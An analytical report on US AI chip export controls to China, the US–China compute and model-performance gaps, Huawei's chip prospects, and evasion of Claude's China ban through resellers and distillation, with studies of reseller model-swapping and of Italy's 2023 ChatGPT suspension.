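The Chinese government has rationed imports of the H200 because it wants Chinese AI companies to use Chinese chips and worries about depending on American ones. Early in 2026, according to Tang and Tran, it reportedly approved some purchases only if the buyer also bought domestic chips in a "70:30" ratio. If that means 70 Chinese chips for every 30 foreign ones, a company that wanted 10,000 H200s would have to buy about 23,000 Chinese chips. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training models, but wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models.

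A delivery needs permission from both governments, so the smaller allowance limits how many chips arrive. Washington had approved about 880,000 chips by May. If Beijing's total was below 200,000, another American approval would have added nothing to China's computing power. The American licence conditions are also hard to judge, because Beijing stopped most of the chips before the conditions could matter.

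### How permission changes behaviour

Nvidia can gain more by designing chips to fit the rules, or by getting the rules changed, than by breaking them. It designed the H20 to fit the rules, and Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision. In January 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told officials writing the export terms that he had met Trump and that "He wants this to go fast". Nvidia also asked to sell its Blackwell chips in China, but the administration did not agree.

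Licensed sales to China made up only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. The agency that licenses those sales also decides whether Nvidia can export to South-East Asia and much of the rest of the world, so Nvidia could lose far more than its Chinese sales by displeasing it. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought that Nvidia stopped its shipments to reassure regulators. If so, Nvidia over-complied by giving up sales for which it held licences. But it also had little reason to send more chips to Hong Kong when Beijing was not letting most of them in.

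Permission affects buyers even before it arrives. Suppose a Chinese company can buy a domestic chip now or wait for an H200 at the same price, and both will be obsolete in four years. Over the full four years the domestic chip would be worth 60 and the H200 100. After t years the company learns whether it may have the H200, with a chance q that the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it buys the domestic chip then. Waiting pays if

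(1 − t/4) × (100q + 60(1 − q)) > 60

If the decision will come in six months, waiting is worthwhile when q, the probability of approval, is above about 0.21. If it will take a year, q has to exceed 0.5, and if it will take two years, waiting is the worse choice even when approval is certain. A modest hope of quick approval can therefore keep buyers away from substitutes, but only while they continue to expect approval soon.

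At first, Chinese companies showed little interest in Nvidia's weaker export-compliant products, which they considered expensive for their performance. The companies turned to these products in 2026 as computing power ran short and they lost hope of wider access, according to NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion*. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card they wanted mainly for inference. The cards cost about $11,400 each, so the orders were worth around $35 billion.

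Nvidia could not promise to fill those orders. One source said customers might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. A company that expects to receive only a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for more than it wants, so the $35 billion probably exaggerates demand. Chinese buyers have also hedged by buying domestic chips, and Huawei in particular has gained market share. Huang has said that American restrictions reduced Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

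Each government can also use its permission in trade talks. Washington allowed sales of the H200 after negotiations with Beijing, while China was restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that many American manufacturers need. But threatening to withdraw licences puts little pressure on Beijing, which is keeping most of the chips out anyway. The threat would worry Alibaba or Tencent more, since they want the chips. Beijing can offer to admit more American chips as a concession, or hold them at the border while it bargains.

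Permission that depends on trade talks is hard for anyone else to plan around. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's shifting policy leaves allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unsure how to plan their industries. Congress has added to the uncertainty. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip exports to adversaries and ban Blackwell sales to China for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

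### Does legal supply displace smuggling?

Licensed sales should draw customers away from smugglers, and the history of Nvidia's H20 chip partly tests this. Smuggling boomed while the US banned H20 sales to China from April to July 2025, and seemed to ease when the US lifted the ban. Epoch AI could not tell whether demand for smuggled chips recovered after Beijing restricted the H20.

The episode fits the theory, but it does not show how many sales the ban caused. Many buyers in those months wanted the much stronger B200, which had only recently become available, and some would have wanted it even if they could have bought H20s. Epoch's model cannot settle the question either, because it assumes that the largest dealers could sell more during the ban (a yearly rate of up to about 40,000 chips each, compared with 12,000 at other times).

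The H200 illustrates the effects of one government permitting a chip while the other holds it back. At the end of October 2026, one dealer's price for an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China was about four times the official list price from early that year. Intermediaries were bringing small quantities of H200s into the mainland. If hundreds of thousands of the chips were in fact in Hong Kong, smugglers had a large supply close to mainland buyers.

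### The case for managed sales and the case against

Supporters of licensed sales want Chinese companies to keep building on American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). On this view, a ban gives Huawei a protected home market and profits it can use to improve its chips and compete abroad. The Korea Times quoted Huang telling investors that shielding Chinese chip makers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position". Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Kessler stressed that they would take place "under controlled conditions".

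Opponents reply that Beijing will build its own chip industry whatever Washington sells. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea that H200 sales would keep China dependent "a delusion". Other opponents object to how China could use the chips in the meantime. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks pointed out that the Justice Department itself had described H200s as "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. They argued that licensing the chips conflicted with the Export Control Reform Act, which aims to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also opposes selling powerful chips to China.

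John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, disputes the claim that Huawei is catching up. In December 2025 he wrote that Huawei's reported gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because Chinese factories would have to make it. He also argued that total computing power matters more than the performance of each chip, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

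The two sides disagree mainly about whether American sales would make China invest less in its own chips. Events in 2026 favour Baker, because Beijing had the chance to become more dependent on Nvidia and mostly turned it down. Supporters can answer that Chinese companies were still eager for Nvidia's products, as the RTX PRO 5500 orders show, but that eagerness helps the American strategy only if Beijing lets the companies buy.

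The surge in Chinese computing power that opponents feared did not happen in 2026 either, because so few H200s arrived. It still could if Beijing let in the stockpile of 600,000 H200s, which would add nearly as much processing power at once as all the chips smuggled into China over several years. Epoch's central estimate for the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

During the H20 dispute, Moolenaar had proposed a compromise in which Washington would allow sales of chips only slightly better than the best that China could make in quantity, and would raise the limit as Chinese factories improved. Chinese chip makers would still lose customers to Nvidia, but Chinese AI developers would get little that they could not buy at home. The policy would also need to limit the number of chips sold. Moolenaar expected Huawei's manufacturing partner to make only 200,000 Ascend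 910B chips in 2025, so 1 million American chips of the same quality would have multiplied China's supply.

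## How far the chip controls have delayed Chinese AI developers

Chinese developers have kept getting American computing power through smugglers, foreign data centres and some licensed sales. Judging what the controls achieved despite this access requires separating three quantities: how much less computing power China has than the United States, how far Chinese models trail American ones, and how much of each gap the controls caused. For example, China could have a tenth as many chips as the United States and still produce models only six months behind. If those models would have been three months behind without the controls, the controls would account for three months of the delay.

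### The gap in computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It attributes about 460,000 to legal imports, a similar number to smuggling, 904,000 to Chinese chip makers and just over 1 million to renting abroad. A second analyst reached nearly the same total by estimating how much compute China's models need for training and for serving users. Chip designers worldwide had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so China had access to about 14 per cent of them.

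Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure falls to about 9 per cent of the world total. This is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which is based on customs records. In October 2026 Epoch calculated that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States, an American advantage of roughly seven to one. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a much larger advantage of about 16 to one. The estimates may differ partly because some researchers count chips by location and others by owner. American companies own many chips in other countries, and Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership estimates.

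Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, adds little to the world's supply. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so their combined computing power is the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's chips. That is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of Epoch's range. These figures assume theoretical peak speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

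The 4 per cent covers one company's output in one year, not China's share of the world's computing power, but it suggests that share is falling. If China had added only Huawei's chips in 2026, and the rest of the world only Nvidia's, China's share would have fallen from about 9 per cent to about 6 per cent. Smuggling, licensed sales and other Chinese chip makers would raise the 6 per cent figure, while Google's chips, among others, would lower it. The total is also growing fast, as the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

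### The gap in model performance

In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

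CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with a statistical method that psychologists developed for school exams. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores ability in points, and every additional 400 points multiply a model's odds of completing a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 14 times as high. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

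The gap varied widely by subject. On one mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a set of hacking challenges, the scores were about 32 and 71 per cent. The programming test was not public, so developers could not have trained their models on it.

The technology news site The Decoder says CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI did commit to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked them afterwards to make the Chinese model look bad. But outsiders can't rerun the non-public tests, and CAISI still chose which subjects to include and how to weight them.

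### Why one estimate is eight months and another is four

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. CAISI measured a single Chinese model, V4 Pro, in April, whereas Epoch averaged over several months and compared open with closed models from any country. CAISI also gave cyber security as much weight as mathematics, and V4 Pro was weak at cyber security.

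Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so nationality probably explains little of the difference, and the period measured may matter more. Epoch AI also compared models by country and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Four months is at the low end of that range, and CAISI's eight months is close to the average.

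The estimated lag also depends on how scores are converted into months. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on its index. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months.

Such differences arise because developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the gap. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new American model scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind the American model it has overtaken and five months behind the one it has not yet reached. A straight line through the American scores passes 105 in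 April, which puts the Chinese model eight months behind. scaling01 prefers to fit lines, as CAISI does, because the first method overestimates the gap and the second underestimates it.

### Evaluations since the spring

According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 tests of specific cyber skills and placed two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind closed models. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that required many steps.

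On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the evaluator Arena's ranking for front-end coding, the programming of what a website's users see. A week later the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

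These results are compatible, because a model can be excellent at building web pages and poor at breaking into software. But the hacking tests matter much more than a web design ranking for judging a policy meant to keep dangerous capabilities from China.

Small percentage gaps can also make models look closer than they are. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best Chinese and American models 2.7 per cent apart. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Bloomberg compared LiveBench test scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best. The trend is informative, but a few points near the top of a test can represent many months of progress, or none if the remaining questions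 are faulty.

The most recent estimates of the gap in months are close to CAISI's. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind. Later that month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) observes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind, even while commentators kept describing China as catching up.

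### Accounts from inside Chinese companies

In November 2026, unnamed people who know Chinese AI developers' plans described the effects of shortages to Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot rents computing power to train its models, mostly from providers abroad. If it loses all foreign capacity, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and one source said that data centres in China could not make up the loss. Moonshot released models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next would ordinarily have been due in January 2027, but the source now expects it around the middle of that year.

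That is a delay of about six months, perhaps the most direct estimate of how far a chip control sets back one developer. It is one person's forecast, and it assumes that Moonshot loses all its foreign computing power. That may not happen, because the company is looking for more capacity in Europe.

Z.AI has also fallen behind and might have to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The new limits on renting are only part of the reason. American companies have also become better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Moonshot has said on the record that Kimi K3's performance came from its own design changes, not distillation.

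Chip controls and measures against distillation (training a model on another model's answers) affect different stages of development, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Developers first train a model on a vast body of data, which takes most of the computing power, and then refine it for particular tasks. Chan expects a shortage of chips to delay the large initial training runs behind flagship models, and the loss of access to American models' answers to slow the smaller releases between flagships. A late flagship could still be evidence of either problem or both.

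### What would have happened without the controls

Even a precise measurement of the gap would not show how much of it the controls caused. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". She may well be right, but Chinese developers would probably have had fewer chips than American ones even without the controls, because they have less to spend. By Epoch's count, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

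The chip controls took years to become tight, so comparing China before and after October 2022 isn't enough to show how much they delayed its AI developers. For about a year, Nvidia could legally sell China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but nearly the same processing speed as the A100 and H100. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, before the US restricted its export. Huawei also bought about $500 million of chip wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a shell company. Chinese developers have used these supplies, along with smuggled and rented chips, so their models from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence of how they would manage without these sources.

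During the same years, distillation and more efficient training narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models, while heavy American spending on data centres widened it. The controls could therefore have had a strong effect even if the gap stayed constant. For example, if Chinese models were eight months behind in both 2024 and 2026, but better training methods would have cut the gap to four months without the controls, the controls would have caused four months of delay.

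The chip controls have reduced China's total computing power by less than the number of blocked sales suggests. Without them, Chinese companies would have bought legally much of what they now smuggle or rent, and they would have bought fewer Huawei chips. China's total would therefore have been lower than today's 2.8 million H100-equivalents plus all the chips that the controls blocked.

### Turning a compute shortfall into months

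EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites research by Epoch AI which found that better methods halve the computing power needed to train a language model of the same quality about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. A developer with too few chips can wait until these improvements make up the difference.

Suppose that efficiency doubles every D months and a Chinese developer has 1/k of its American rival's computing power. To match the rival's current model it must wait until efficiency has risen k times, which takes

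D × log₂k months

A developer with a quarter of the computing power (k = 4) has to wait for the efficiency of its methods to double twice. That takes 10 months if each doubling takes 5 months (D = 5), but 28 months if methods improve more slowly and each doubling takes 14 months (D = 14).

In reality both developers also acquire more chips. If each one's computing power doubles every H months, the waiting time becomes

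log₂k / (1/D + 1/H) months

Growth of 2.5 times a year, the pace at which AI chip sales have risen, means a doubling about every nine months.

| Rival's advantage (k) | No new chips, fast progress (D = 5) | No new chips, slow progress (D = 14) | New chips, fast progress | New chips, slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 14 months | 3 months | 5.5 months |
| 4 times | 10 months | 28 months | 6 months | 11 months |
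| 8 times | 15 months | 42 months | 10 months | 16 months |

The controls caused only part of each delay. Suppose a developer has an eighth as many chips as its rival but would have had a quarter as many without the controls. The controls have then halved its computing power, which adds about 3 to 5.5 months to its delay if both companies keep buying chips. The rest of the delay comes from having less money or a later start.

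The calculation assumes that quality depends only on computing power and efficiency, that the rivals adopt each new method at the same time, and that the ratio of their computing power never changes. The delay grows if American companies keep their best methods secret and shrinks if the Chinese developer learns from American models' answers. The Chinese developer could also train for longer. With a quarter of the chips, a three-month training run would take a year and finish nine months late, and the chips would be unavailable for experiments or customers in the meantime.

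For the seven-to-one ratio in computing power between the two countries, the formula gives a delay of about 9 to 15 months with new chips. Most recent measurements put the gap at 4 to 8 months. Distillation may explain some of the difference. National totals of computing power also overstate China's disadvantage in training, because American companies need much of theirs to serve more users.

Better methods gradually weaken any control that sets a fixed limit on computing power. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can rent up to 757 H100s in one foreign data centre. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a model that would now take four and a half years to train on those chips would take about 165 days if training started 27 months later. To keep that model out of reach, BIS would have to halve the limit every eight months. By the time a Chinese company could train that model,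 American developers would have used the same methods to train something better, so the controls could still preserve an American lead after they stopped blocking a particular capability.

### Do the controls strengthen Huawei?

Critics argue that the controls backfire by protecting Huawei's home market, an argument supporters of licensed sales also make, and by costing Nvidia revenue it could have spent on research. Huawei's AI chip revenue rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. But demand for AI chips soared almost everywhere in those years, so Huawei's sales would have grown even without the controls.

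High black-market prices give buyers a strong reason to switch to Huawei's chips. In early December 2026 a smuggled B300 cost about $375,000, while Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT. For the price of one smuggled B300, a company could buy 18 Ascends, with a combined peak speed more than two and a half times that of the B300. It would also have to pay for servers, and it might not find the chips, since Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 in 2026.

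Software is a bigger obstacle to using Chinese chips than one would expect from their peak speed. Epoch AI calls it bug-prone and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis also reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Huawei's engineers learn what to fix from such failures. Epoch thinks this could become self-reinforcing, as better software attracts more developers, who then expose more faults.

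DeepSeek V4 is the strongest evidence that Chinese developers can adapt to scarcity. CAISI found it cheaper to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In the VOA report, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said DeepSeek and Z.AI have been working with Huawei on systems built around its chips. But V4's results do not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training, and CAISI ran the model on Nvidia H200s and B200s. Chan said in December 2026 that "the real benchmark going forward" would be models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo considers 2027 the critical year for learning whether the Huawei systems can sustain long training runs.

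The loss to American companies is harder to estimate. At the official Chinese price of an H200 in early 2026, the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD applied to ship to China would have brought in more than $90 billion. But neither company could count on Chinese customers buying that many, and Nvidia is short of memory. While supply is tight, Nvidia can often sell a chip elsewhere if it can't sell it in China. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand.

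Supporters of the controls reply that extra customers don't help Huawei much if it can't make more chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that American and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese manufacturers from meeting demand at home or abroad. Like other opponents of licensed sales, it expects the Chinese government to create a market for Chinese chips whatever the US allows to be sold. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

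Epoch's account of the factories supports this reply. The US restricts sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia. Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 750,000 will use slower memory. The rest depend on smuggled HBM or a stockpile that should run out that year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output might remain around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

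Judging by these figures, Huawei is very unlikely to catch Nvidia this decade, but China does not need to match Nvidia's output to have enough chips for many purposes. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make chips with the computing power of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be no more than 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but four to six times all the computing power China had around the start of 2026.

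The equipment controls also have gaps. Huawei plans to make up for its less advanced circuits by stacking layers of them, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching its AI chips in 2030. The controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Stacking large AI chips is much harder than stacking small phone chips, because a fault in either layer can ruin both. Nvidia expects to stack its AI chips two years before Huawei does, and with denser circuits. Huawei may fail, but it chose stacking partly because it could buy the machines.

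## Blocking AI models by country

A Chinese company without enough chips to train a model as good as Claude could in principle pay to use Claude over the internet. But Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, refuses to serve China, and so does OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A government can also block a foreign model, as Italy did with ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. People found ways around both kinds of block, but these workarounds do not show how many others gave up.

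### Anthropic's restrictions on China

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited use in China, but some Chinese companies got access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic barred those subsidiaries too. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibits an organisation from using Claude, wherever it operates, if its ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic does not sell. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from such countries.

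The wording about control matters when ownership runs through a chain of companies. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a Singaporean firm. Multiplying the shares gives only 48 per cent, but the Chinese company still controls the firm, so the ban appears to apply.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so Claude might end up serving the Chinese military. It also feared that Chinese companies would use distillation to build competing models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technological sanctions on China. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes the rule as the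 first public move by a major American AI company to bar customers because of who owns them, and reports that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users, such as those whose accounts its systems flag, for a government photo ID and a live selfie. In May, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, wrote in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that no other major consumer AI service had gone so far. But she added that she could still use Claude in mainland China without triggering a check.

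### Why resold Claude costs less than the official price

Resellers offer access to Claude in China quite openly. Qian lists students, professors, hobbyists, programmers and some companies among their customers. Resellers typically charge 1 yuan for usage that Anthropic would bill at $1, or about 14 per cent of the official price. The cheapest charge 10 per cent or less. The extra price m in the decision rule is therefore negative for resold Claude, unlike for smuggled chips, which cost more than legal ones.

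A smuggler has to buy each chip at roughly its ordinary price, whereas a reseller can often get access to Claude for much less than Anthropic charges per request. Developers who use the API pay for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes, but subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. If a $200 subscription covers requests that would cost $2,000 through the API, a reseller who shares it among several customers can break even by charging 10 per cent of the API price. Some resellers exploit discounts and free credit, and others use accounts bought with stolen cards, which may cost them almost nothing. Qian could not establish how common such accounts are.

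Resellers can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model than the customer paid for. Someone who pays for Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, cannot see whether a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese model wrote the answer. The reseller can also store and sell the requests and answers. Programmers' requests may contain their employers' code, and Claude's answers are useful for training other models. Some Chinese developers say that resellers make their real profit from these records. According to Qian, nobody has verified that resellers sell them systematically, although collections of Claude's answers with no clear source do circulate online.

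The low price leaves out some of the cost of getting round the block, which falls on Anthropic and the victims of card theft. Customers also risk getting worse answers, losing their privacy and losing access to the service.

### Independent tests of resold models

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, mostly by authors in places such as China. To assess quality, the researchers tested three popular resellers between September and December 2025, not all 17 as Qian writes. They compared the resellers' versions of eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models with the official versions, but did not test Claude.

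To identify a model, the researchers sent it a set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 46 per cent, the answers most resembled a different model from the one advertised. When they tried the method on servers whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged an honest server 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm.

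The individual matches are less certain. The model that two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small would probably have done much worse. In four of the 11 cases, the answers resembled those of a larger or newer model from the same developer, so customers may not have received worse answers.

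A model can also pass the identity test and still give poor answers. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84 per cent of questions from a medical exam correctly through the official service, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers limited how long the model could reason, to save money. Access through a reseller may not last, since four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

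Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, did test Claude. They bought access to Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or both from 20 resellers, half of which charged less than the official price. For each model they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten cheap resellers differed clearly from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 7 per cent of the time, so the result only suggests a link between price and quality. Zhang and colleagues found no such link.

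At the worst reseller, Opus 5 got 41 per cent of the answers right, compared with 100 per cent through Anthropic. Wu and colleagues do not conclude that this reseller had swapped the model, because hidden instructions or different settings can also cause wrong answers. A reseller can also swap the model for some answers and still pass the test. In simulations where a reseller replaced about a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, the test detected this only 4 per cent of the time.

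For identical requests, five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five, which did charge for the extra tokens. On one question, the official count was 36 tokens and this reseller's was 4,418. Even at a tenth of the official price per token, that input could cost up to 12 times as much as it would from the official service. The real increase would probably be smaller, because most of the extra tokens were cached (stored from earlier requests) and sellers may charge less for those. The same surplus would add only about 4 per cent to a request of 100,000 tokens.

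These resellers had English websites, and Wu and colleagues tested them from the United States, so their results may not hold for the Chinese market that Qian describes. The figures still help to show when a cheap but less accurate service is worth buying. Suppose that the official service charges P for a task and answers correctly with probability h. A reseller charges rP and answers correctly with probability k. If finding and fixing a wrong answer costs c, the reseller is cheaper overall when

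rP + (1 − k)c < P + (1 − h)c

which means

c < (1 − r)P/(h − k)

Opus 5 got 70 per cent of answers right through one cheap reseller, compared with 99 per cent through official access. If that reseller charged a tenth of the official price, it would be the better choice only when a wrong answer cost the user less than about 3.1 times the official price of the task. That may be true for a hobbyist, but it is unlikely for a professional programmer, who could easily lose half an hour to a mistake in a task that officially costs a few cents.

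A programmer in China cannot use Claude's official service, so the realistic alternative to a reseller is usually a Chinese model. If the reseller passes off a Chinese model as Claude, the customer has exposed private data to a stranger for a model they could have used directly.

### Copying Claude's answers

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused Chinese AI developers of coordinated distillation of its models, and said that a single network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House warned in a memo of 23 April of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese organisations using "tens of thousands" of accounts held by intermediaries. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, but that model came out after both documents, so the denial does not address their claims.

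Qian quotes both documents and argues that they misdescribe the market. They present the intermediaries as a tool that a few Chinese AI companies created to copy American models, whereas she describes a much larger trade serving ordinary users. If she is right, the number of false accounts is a poor measure of distillation, because a network may also carry everyday requests from thousands of programmers. The count could also miss some distillation, since an AI company that bought a reseller's records would need no accounts of its own.

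A developer needs many answers to improve a model, so a block that only reduces the supply can still slow the developer down, just as limits on chips can. But the block can restrict only new answers, especially those from newly released models, because the developer keeps the answers it already has.

If Z.AI's next flagship model is late, better protection against distillation may be part of the reason. But that protection includes measures other than blocking China, so a delay would not show how much the block achieved.

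The resale market also makes it harder to catch dangerous users. When a request comes through a reseller, Anthropic sees the reseller's account instead of the person who wrote the request. Qian says resellers can replace a closed account within hours. The person behind a harmful request may then carry on without noticing the closure.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

The Chinese case has no clear date when access ended, so it is hard to know what people would have done without the block. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT is easier to study because it came suddenly and lasted only about four weeks. The Italian data protection authority announced it on 31 March 2023, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. Access returned at the end of April, after OpenAI had responded to the authority's concerns.

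Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days from 27 to 30 March and the four from 3 to 6 April. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the ban as

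(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

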